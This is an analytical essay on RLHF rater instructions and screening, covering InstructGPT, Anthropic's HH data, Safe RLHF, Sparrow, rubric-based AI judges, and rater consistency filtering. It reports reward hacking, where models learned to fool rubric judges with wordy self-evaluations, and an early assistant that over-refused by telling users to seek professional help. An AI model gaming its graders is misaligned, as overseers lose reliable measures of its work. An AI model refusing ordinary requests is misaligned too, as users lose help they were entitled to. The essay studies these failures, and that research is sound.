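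The researchers used "sensitive" to mean anything that could cause strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. A cheerful email with a false deadline doesn't cause such feelings, so a candidate could score perfectly on the flagging test and still miss the false deadline. That test selected people who notice flaws visible on the page, which raters are least likely to miss anyway. The writing test was probably a better measure of ethical perception, since a candidate had to work out what was delicate about a prompt before she could answer it well. But the researchers had already chosen the prompts for being sensitive, so she knew there was something to find.

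Much of the screening rewarded agreement with the researchers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgments to new cases from raters who supply independent evidence or who have authority as representatives of the public. He places InstructGPT mainly in the first group. Ouyang and colleagues likewise write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Hiring people who agree with the researchers suits that purpose, but it protects poorly against fading, because a candidate who noticed a deception that the researchers had overlooked would have lost points for it.

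### What agreement can hide

OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors through the same companies, without screening them, and kept their labels out of the training data. The unscreened contractors agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points), compared with 72.6 percent (plus or minus 1.5) for the screened ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the unscreened group may have had easier answers to compare.

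Neither figure tells us how well the contractors noticed ethical flaws. Suppose a share $p$ of raters notice the false deadline and choose email B, while everyone else chooses A. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If nobody notices the deadline, raters always agree. Agreement falls to 68 percent if one in five notices it and to 50 percent if half do, and it returns to 100 percent only when everyone does. A screening test that found a few more perceptive people could therefore lower agreement while improving the labels. This might be why the screened group agreed less, but differences of taste over length or tone would produce the same gap.

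Another result suggests that the contractors had broadly similar preferences. The researchers divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4 percent of the time and the choices of contractors in the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model generalizes to other people. But it would generalize just as well if the contractors shared a blind spot as it would if they shared sound judgment.

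Contractors also could not easily correct one another, because only one person labeled most comparisons, to keep costs down. If that person overlooked the deadline, no other contractor's label could offset hers. The reward model would still learn from other comparisons with similar flaws, but this would help only if enough other contractors noticed those flaws.

### Flags beside the rating

Contractors did more than rank. They first saw each answer separately, gave it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. After that they ranked all the answers to the prompt. Some of the questions concerned quality, such as whether the answer followed the instruction or made up facts. Others asked about specific harms:

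- sexual content
- violent content
- encouraging, or failing to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- denigrating a protected class
- harmful advice

A further question asked whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

These flags probably worked against fading for the harms they named, much as the list of abnormalities helped the radiologists. A contractor who has just answered a question about self-harm is likely to have it in mind when she ranks the answers. But no flag covered answers that would deceive a third party. The question about made-up facts came closest, and the researchers reported it for tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries. It is unclear whether a contractor would have applied it to a sales email.

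Earlier in the project, OpenAI asked contractors a more general question about whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because contractors had to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. Many prompts came from customers trying out the model on a test page, and contractors could not see where the text would end up.

This was a fair objection, but the general question, unlike the specific flags, could catch harms that nobody had thought to list. Some harms also take little speculation to identify. The user who asked for the renewal email mentioned that many of the customers were elderly, so a contractor knew who would read it. OpenAI could have asked whether an answer would mislead the people it was meant for, with a "can't tell" option for prompts that gave no context. Ouyang and colleagues knew that users and the people they serve can have different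 interests. They mention a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, though those people may not want that.

### How the trained model behaved

The clearest evidence about harm comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some rude or violent, for a model to complete. The researchers told the models to be polite, respectful and unbiased, told them to be as biased and offensive as possible, or gave them no further instruction. An automatic tool called Perspective then gave more toxic completions higher scores. The table gives the scores for the largest models, including an intermediate one that had only learned to imitate contractors' answers.

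| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | After imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no better without an instruction, and much worse when asked to be offensive. Human ratings confirmed the first two results. The intermediate model, trained only by imitation, was already about as respectful on request as InstructGPT, so the rankings added little there. The large rise in toxicity when the model was asked to be offensive came later, when OpenAI trained it to score well on the reward model. However, raters liked the intermediate model's completions least, so Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its low toxicity scores may partly reflect short or broken completions.

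InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. One of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in the group they suggest, for example by calling a hard worker Carl or Jerome. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT assigned more uneven probabilities, which count as more bias on this test, whether or not the more probable sentence is the stereotypical one. As with the biased reference letters, contractors could hardly have seen this pattern while ranking the answers to one prompt.

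OpenAI reports in a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that flags for sexual or violent content, denigration and encouragement of abuse were about as rare for InstructGPT's answers to customers as for GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm in the real world. The priority given to helpfulness is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI did not train a comparison model on rankings that put harmlessness first. Almost any training that makes a model better at following instructions will also make it better at following an instruction to be offensive.

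Truthfulness also ranked below helpfulness in training, but it still improved. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25 percent of the time, the intermediate model 27 percent and InstructGPT 69 percent. Evidently, labels can still reflect a criterion that has lower priority. A false answer is usually unhelpful, so contractors could penalize it while putting helpfulness first. They had no such reason to penalize an insult that the user had requested, or a lie that would help the user sell something.

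OpenAI had also told contractors to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty). Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

### Unnoticed or set aside

A contractor who ranked an offensive completion first after a user had asked for offensive text almost certainly noticed that it was offensive, but set that aside because her instructions put helpfulness first. InstructGPT's compliance with harmful requests therefore does not look like a result of ethical fading, in which contractors told to look for helpfulness would have stopped seeing harm. The researchers also saw the problem, since they described it in the paper and put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in their evaluations.

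Fading is more plausible for flaws that the prompt did not request. Only about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts contained sensitive content. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, and Ouyang and colleagues' examples of these include a request for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. An answer could exaggerate a danger to children to sell a product, and a contractor concentrating on whether it was a good advertisement might not notice.

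The flags could help separate these explanations. If a contractor flagged an answer for harmful advice and still ranked it first, she saw the flaw and either judged that other merits outweighed it or set it aside on instruction. If she left the flag blank and a careful reviewer later found harmful advice, she may have missed it or disagreed about what counts as harmful.

OpenAI's two orders of priority would allow a better test. Similar contractors would rate the same answers, some told to put helpfulness first and others harmlessness. If putting helpfulness first keeps people from noticing harm, the first group should flag fewer harms. If people notice the harm but follow the instruction anyway, both groups should flag about equally often but rank the answers differently. Because asking for flags prompts people to look for harm, another group should rank the answers without flagging and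 then answer an open question about what they noticed.

OpenAI did not release the data needed for even the simpler comparison. The project's public repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), lists a model card, samples from benchmark tests and the instructions for the final evaluations and toxicity ratings, but not the rankings, the flags or the instructions for labeling the training data. The missing data might not settle the question. Contractors rarely flagged harm, and OpenAI revised both the instructions and the list of flags during the project, so a change in flagging could have several causes.

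### Research on rater instructions since then

Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels and, through them, models. A year later, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no public research had examined how the framing of instructions affects this kind of training. Related work on labeling existed by then, including the comparison of questions about facts with questions about rules, but it concerned classifiers, not preferences between a model's answers.

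Later studies have covered parts of this gap. One is the 2025 experiment on the wording of preference questions, though it had no ethical content. Other researchers have varied the instructions given to AI raters, which is much cheaper than using human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared a short prompt, which essentially asked which answer was better, with a detailed one like the guidelines human raters receive. *AIR* (2025) compared six ways of getting labels from an AI rater by training a model on each set of labels, and a strategy called "Single-Basic" did best with each of two raters. The comparison used general benchmarks such as MT-Bench and LiveBench, so a strategy could score best even if it led the rater to overlook deception.

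Some projects have given raters a different instruction without comparing it with the usual kind. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which more than 3,000 people in five countries judged answers by their own opinion instead of an external rubric. This removes the company's order of priorities, but raters still have their own, and someone who has just asked for help with an email may well put helpfulness first.

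Coyne argues that InstructGPT's instructions were also unclear because OpenAI asked contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, their own views or the standards of their community. In OpenAI's anonymous survey, all 19 contractors who responded agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Coyne anticipates this sort of objection, suggesting that raters may not be able to articulate the difficulty. He may be right, since people can be confident about an instruction and still interpret it differently, but he does not test this with raters.

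Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context and interpret identical questions differently. In two preference datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that harm labels can change depending on which raters are included, but it doesn't identify instructions as the cause.

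Two newer methods could help with the question that InstructGPT leaves open. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which words raters looked at while they decided which of two answers was more helpful. Such a record could show whether a rater skipped the line about Friday, but not whether she recognized it as a deception.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) presents the other method, which replaces the single overall judgment with a rubric, a list of separate features that each contribute to the reward. If someone has thought to put deception on the rubric, developers can see how much it adds to or subtracts from the reward and change that amount. They could then correct a reward model that favors invented deadlines, even without knowing whether raters failed to notice the deadlines or ignored them.

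## Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

InstructGPT's reward model learned from a single overall ranking, so OpenAI had to tell its contractors which criterion came first. A company can avoid this by asking raters about harm in a separate question. The question prompts them to look for deception and lets them report any they see without weighing it against the answer's merits.

### Separate tasks for separate goals

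*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant for which crowdworkers did two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked a model for help with anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. In the red teaming task, they tried to make the model "behave badly" and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The first round of data collection produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

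The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply in the red-teaming data, as did a model trained only on red teaming at picking the more helpful reply. This means that each model systematically preferred the wrong reply. If someone asks how to rob a bank, for instance, a model trained only on helpfulness will probably score a detailed plan above a refusal.

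This result supports the last step in the argument about ethical fading, which is that training passes raters' omissions on to the model. It provides little evidence on whether raters overlook harm, since people in the helpfulness task probably met few harmful requests. Training on both datasets largely solved the problem, and the larger models did well with a wide range of mixtures.

However, nobody judged the same reply for both helpfulness and harm. A request for a renewal email belongs in the helpfulness task, where raters aren't asked separately about harm. Red teamers are unlikely to request an ordinary sales email because they are trying to provoke something shocking. Both groups could therefore miss the invented Friday deadline.

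Anthropic included honesty in the helpfulness question, telling crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". Its longer instructions also warned that the model often fabricated websites. Crowdworkers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click. They may not have clicked, which would not be ethical fading. Even so, the result suggests that a warning inside a broad question affects ratings less than a question that raters have to answer.

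The reward model had a similar weakness. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections, with the wrong number of electors, higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The error may be partly explained by the fact that Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies, while the reward model had trained only on replies from models.

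### Two questions about the same answer

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The crowdworkers then ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

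One category covers nonviolent unethical behavior "such as lying or cheating", so a rater who works through the list has a reason to think about the Friday deadline. But she may think only of users who ask how to cheat.

| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| One overall preference | 61.65% |
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| Safety alone | 66.53% |

In their spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but less than 80 percent of the overall preferences.

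These figures are good evidence that separate questions make labels more consistent, but not that they help raters notice more harms. Two raters who both see a harm can disagree about the overall ranking because they weigh the harm differently. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement even if raters notice no more harms than before.

The annotation team warned that crowdworkers might struggle to ignore harm when ranking helpfulness, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test, which required 90 percent agreement with the researchers' answers.

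### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a second network, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which raters ranked answer $h$ as more harmful than answer $l$, the training penalty is

$$-\log\sigma(C_h-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_h C_h)-\log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

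where $C$ is an answer's cost and $s$ is $+1$ if raters labeled that answer harmful and $-1$ if they labeled it safe. The first term is the same kind of penalty that trains a reward model. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. An answer with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the penalty if raters called it harmful, but 2.13 if they called it safe. Zero therefore marks a boundary between safe and unsafe, which an ordinary reward score doesn't have.

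The researchers then trained the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le -d$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the model's answer. The researchers choose $d$. In practice, training subtracts the cost, multiplied by $\lambda$, from the reward. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so training puts more weight on avoiding harm when the model's answers are too harmful on average.

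Ideally, the limit would apply to every answer, but Dai and colleagues applied it to the average because they found the stricter version difficult to guarantee. A model can therefore meet the limit while still giving some harmful answers. If its safe answers score −5 for harm and its harmful ones score 8, a model that gives one harmful answer in ten averages −3.7, which meets a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stricter requirements, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

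A stricter limit doesn't help with harm that raters overlook. If they label the email with the false deadline as safe, the cost model learns to give such emails a low cost, so the limit doesn't discourage them.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after three rounds of training. Ratings from human comparisons suggest that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness. Much of this improvement may come from things other than the separate questions, such as the adversarial prompts that the researchers added after the first round. Some of the test prompts also targeted the 14 harm categories that raters had used, so the results are weaker evidence about harms outside that list.

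For a closer comparison, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give one overall preference for the answers from the first round, then trained a model on those preferences in the usual way. That model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This result is encouraging, but the question and the training method both changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from changing the question.

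### One rule at a time

DeepMind divided the question of harm much further. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web. They wrote 23 rules for it to follow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had.

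To find out whether specific rules help, the researchers collected 538 conversations in which people tried to elicit violations of one specific rule. In another 540, people tried to elicit violations of a general rule against harmful statements, and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. People given a specific rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it. The difference was particularly clear for financial advice, which the other group seemed less likely to think of even though it was on their list.

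This is relevant to what raters pay attention to, because both groups were shown the rule but only one had to act on it. Provoking a violation is a different task from noticing one, but a rater whose guidelines mention deception in a long list of harms may well be like the group that was only shown the rule.

Other raters then judged the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, a model that learned the rules individually would pick out the one with the violation about 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a model that learned only a general safe-or-unsafe label from the same data.

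Sparrow's training combined these judgments with ordinary preferences from raters who chose the best reply. Many of those raters had never done the task about rules, and Glaese and colleagues write that they "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". The researchers did not measure whether or how often this happened. The finished chatbot broke a rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

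### Rewording the question

A company might hope to get the same benefit more cheaply by rewording its existing question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question affects people's answers. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of paths. Some answered "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

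With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly in the intended direction. The question about decision-making had no reliable effect on choices, but both questions improved the training results. In a follow-up where the game included random events, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted choices towards the pattern it was meant to encourage, and one shifted them towards the other's intended pattern.

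Giving people information worked more reliably. The researchers showed groups of about 40 people the relevant score beside each path without telling them to use it, and choices clearly moved towards that score. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked, in groups of ten. But the effect disappeared when those who had learned the harder calculation moved to a different game, perhaps because they were tired.

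For the renewal email, this suggests that adding the word "honest" to the question may not help much. An interface that shows the user's request beside every date and price in the answer might help more, because the rater could see that the user never mentioned Friday. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could display a score only because they had written the rules of the game, and honesty has no such score.

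Their paper also cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed an AI system would learn from those choices. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they wanted it to have. It might therefore help to tell raters that a model will learn from their choices how to write to elderly customers, but this would be a strong ethical cue and could make them stricter than the company intends.

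### Different kinds of judgment

Coyne also recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, but for reasons unrelated to attention. He argues that different questions about an answer have different kinds of standards. Whether a medication dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a company should find raters who know the correct dose. What counts as offensive depends on a community, so raters should resemble that community. The company may reasonably ask raters to follow its own taste on tone. He thinks a representative group of raters should have some authority to decide politically controversial questions.

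If a company combines these questions in one judgment, any choice of raters will be wrong for some of them. A quality check that removes people who disagree with the company makes sense for judging tone, but is counterproductive if the company wants to learn what a community finds offensive. Coyne argues that better methods of combining the votes can't fix this, because the problem starts when the company selects and instructs its raters.

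Coyne's argument also applies to questions about harm. For the renewal email, the company could have anyone check whether the user mentioned a deadline. It could ask older people whether they would feel misled, then decide, alone or with outside input, how much that should count. Coyne cites earlier work in which labels for separate aspects of an answer worked better than overall labels, and he acknowledges running several processes costs more. He also calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters, since his own argument is philosophical.

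### AI judges and their rubrics

AI judges can answer many separate questions much more cheaply than people can. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained models using helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness judgments from an AI system that applied a set of written principles. Developers now often give an AI judge a rubric for each prompt. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted score.

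Suppose the rubric for the renewal email gives 4 points for a reason to renew now, 3 for a friendly tone and 3 for clearly explaining the price and how to renew. Email A scores 7, with 4 points for its invented Friday deadline, which the rubric doesn't penalize, and 3 for its friendly tone. Email B meets only the last criterion and scores 3.

The judge might detect that the deadline is a lie but be unable to report it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) prompts the judge to return true or false for each criterion and forbids explanations. If the rubric names only the goal, a judge that follows these instructions will leave the lie out of its verdicts even if it detects it. The prompt does allow negative points for undesirable behavior, such as inventing a deadline.

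Developers often have an AI write the rubric too, which makes omissions more likely to go unnoticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) warns that rubrics written directly from a user's request can leave out essential criteria, and gives two cases in which a poor answer earned full reward. A rubric based on a request for a persuasive email could easily omit honesty, because the user didn't ask for it.

A stronger judge would not necessarily reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* regrades answers with a stronger judge during training and looks for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. Such a gap can show that the training judge has become too generous on the listed criteria. But if honesty isn't among those criteria, both judges can give the dishonest email the same high score.

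A judge's biases also affect the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. A model in training can learn to exploit those biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models fooled the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own work. The researchers in that case proposed new criteria to counter this only after they had discovered it.

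These papers deal with the general quality of answers, not ethical flaws. To test directly whether AI judges overlook deception when the rubric omits it, an experimenter could plant the same lies in a set of answers and give one group of judges a rubric that names only the goal and another group a rubric that also mentions deception. A third group could answer an open question about what, if anything, is wrong with each answer, which would show whether judges recognize the lies at all.

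### The costs of a separate question

A list of harms will always be incomplete. When people probed Sparrow under the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, mostly misinformation or dangerous information. A list might also make raters worse at noticing other harms, just as the radiologists searching for lung nodules overlooked a breast mass, but we don't know whether it does. A company can ask a general question alongside the specific ones, as Glaese and colleagues suggest. Raters agree less about general harm, but this matters less if the company uses their answers to find new rules rather than to train the model.

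Raters miss some harms with both kinds of question. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but its bias score on questions without enough information to answer rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training. On this scale, 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every answer reinforces a stereotype. As with the biased reference letters, a rater who sees only one conversation can't detect this bias.

Asking about harm can also make a model too cautious. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the red-teaming task, in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply. Their choices taught the model what to avoid but not how to reply well to a difficult request, and a simple refusal was enough to score well. The researchers recommend having people pick the best reply instead, though some crowdworkers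 in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes Dai and colleagues' cost model for a similar tendency. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the ranking still assigns one a higher cost, and the paper shows two safe answers that the model scored as unsafe. This is weak evidence, because the examples come from the developers of a rival method, and the safety labels in Dai and colleagues' formula should keep the costs of both answers below zero, the range for safe answers. But in Dai and colleagues' own tests, the cost models misclassified about 4 to 15 percent of answers. Human raters may instead label unsafe answers as safe, since people tend to be lenient when they apply a rule.

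Someone still has to decide how much harm to accept for how much help. Bai and colleagues decided this through their mixture of training data, and Dai and colleagues through their limit on average cost. In the example rubric, a 5-point penalty for an invented deadline would lower email A's score to 2 and let B win with 3, but a 3-point penalty would leave A ahead by 4 to 3. Coyne leaves open who should set such weights, but points out that any single reward already contains a weighting, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

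An explicit number at least lets other people challenge the decision, but it can be hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues tightened their limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, and readers can't tell from either figure how many deceptive emails a company would accept.

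## Which raters notice, and how selection changes the data

A company can choose its raters as well as its questions. Data teams often drop raters who seem careless or erratic, which makes the labels less noisy but can also shift them in a particular direction. This filtering removes few of the raters who consistently miss the same flaw.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs that raters' answers don't reflect settled views. They used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were.

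The researchers' simplest measure of inconsistency is the share of pairs of very similar items that the same person scored at least 15 points apart. That share was 36 percent in PluriHarms. In PRISM it was 20 percent in the main analysis but 55 percent in an appendix analysis with far more pairs, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

In 44 cases in PRISM, a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

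| Type | What the researchers think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no view but had to give a score | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
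| Genuine preference | The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking, so the researchers inferred these types. They classified swings on greetings as non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about one.

In PluriHarms, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for much the same thing that included the phrase "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but the rater may not have noticed that the second request was dangerous.

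Their results on harm come from a different measure, which uses the variance of a rater's scores (the average squared distance from their mean). It compares the variance within one theme, such as privacy, with the variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that rater's scores:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets}}$$

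Suppose a rater scores five privacy requests at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The variance of these scores is 50. If random sets of five of her scores have an average variance of 500, her ratio is 0.1, which counts as very consistent. A ratio of 1 would mean that her scores within the theme vary as much as her scores in general.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between them. The paper's abstract describes the shift from filtering as more than 13 points, but that is the full gap.

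The finding that filtering reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11 percent and the two counts together are nearly 19 percent. The published figure therefore seems to combine both comparisons. The paper doesn't give the direction of each reversal, but consistent raters gave higher scores, so most of the 17 probably went from harmless to harmful.

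The way consistency is measured could create part of its link with strictness, so the link doesn't show that careful raters are stricter. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a plan for stalking has a high variance within the theme, so she looks less consistent than a colleague who gives both requests 90, though she may be an excellent judge. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

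### A blind spot can look like consistency

A rater who never recognizes an invented deadline as a deception might give every email that contains one a harm score of 5. Her variance for these emails would be zero, and so would her inconsistency ratio. If the company showed her the same email a month later, she would give it the same score. Under the four types above, her answers would look like a genuine preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using for training.

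Her colleague notices the deception in three emails out of five, so his scores jump between 5 and 80. A company that filters raters by consistency could therefore remove him and keep her, even though she never notices the deception.

Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who misread a criterion. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test but won't be answering the question the company asked. To find such misreadings, they suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. Interviews are less useful against ethical fading, because a rater can't describe a flaw she didn't see. The researchers also suggest checking whether some groups of raters answer particular items differently from others, which could reveal a blind spot if at least one group doesn't share it.

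### Who pays attention to ethics

Companies could try to hire raters who are more likely to notice ethical problems. Reynolds (2008), in *Moral attentiveness*, introduced a scale for how much people habitually perceive and think about moral matters. People rate how far they agree with 12 statements, such as "On a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas". In five studies with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, Reynolds linked higher scores to moral awareness, moral behavior, and remembering and reporting more morally relevant conduct. *A Social Cognitive Perspective on the Relationships Between Ethics Education, Moral Attentiveness* (2013) found higher scores among people who had studied business ethics, although people who already care about ethics may be more likely to take such courses.

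The scale would make a poor hiring test. Applicants can easily guess which answers the company wants, and people who overlook ethical dilemmas can't report how many they have overlooked.

Profession may matter too. Jordan (2009) gave managers and academics ambiguous descriptions of business situations. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* reports that, compared with academics, managers were less likely to detect moral issues than business issues. Jordan attributes this to managers having had far more practice in thinking about profitability. This explanation resembles Gioia's account of his work at Ford, and it suggests that a former marketer might be especially likely to see the Friday deadline as good technique.

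*An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* also describes a test that avoids words such as "ethical". Participants imagine they are on a company task force, read about a problem, and choose which of eight statements are relevant to it. Four statements express business values and four express moral ones, such as "No one should be unjustifiably favored". Participants then divide ten points among the statements they chose.

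The average moral score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 for 61 business managers and bankers and 0.46 for 34 employees of non-governmental organizations (NGOs). Based on the published figures, the difference is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large, but it may arise because people who care about moral issues choose to work for NGOs. The groups did not differ significantly in their sensitivity to business issues.

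The score combines noticing an issue with giving it weight, which is a problem for studying fading. It multiplies the share of moral statements a person selects by the share of points she gives them. A manager who selects all four moral statements but gives them three of the ten points scores 0.3, and so does an NGO employee who selects only two but gives them six points. The score therefore doesn't distinguish noticing more from caring more. Low scores among bankers could mean that they overlook moral issues, or that they see them but consider other things more important.

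Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2021), in *Moral sensitivity in business*, revised the test so that participants could rate moral and business statements as equally important. In samples of 651 and 599 German and Swiss employees, people who rated business issues as more important also tended to rate moral issues as more important, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.31. Caring about business apparently doesn't have to reduce concern for ethics, although some people rate everything as important, which would produce a positive correlation by itself. The correlations also compare different people, whereas fading concerns what happens when the same person takes on a goal. A rater who is alert to both kinds of issue in a questionnaire might still miss a deception while looking for helpfulness.

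### Disagreements about safety

Research on demographic groups is closer to raters' work because it uses conversations with chatbots. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States with a deliberate mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

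Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers counted a rating of a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

Agreement within ethnic groups varied, and the ranking depended on the statistic. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one measure. On two others, white raters agreed most and the 13 multiracial raters least. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed these conversations and a larger set rated in the United States and India. It found that ethnicity, gender and age influence ratings in combination, and that their influence depends on the content of the conversation. A company therefore can't assume that adding a few women or older people will have the same effect on every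 kind of answer.

These differences probably reflect judgment more than noticing, since the questionnaire asked everyone about each type of harm. But a rater who is asked about bias may still miss a particular stereotype, and the median rater took only two minutes to read a conversation and answer all the questions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from rater error.

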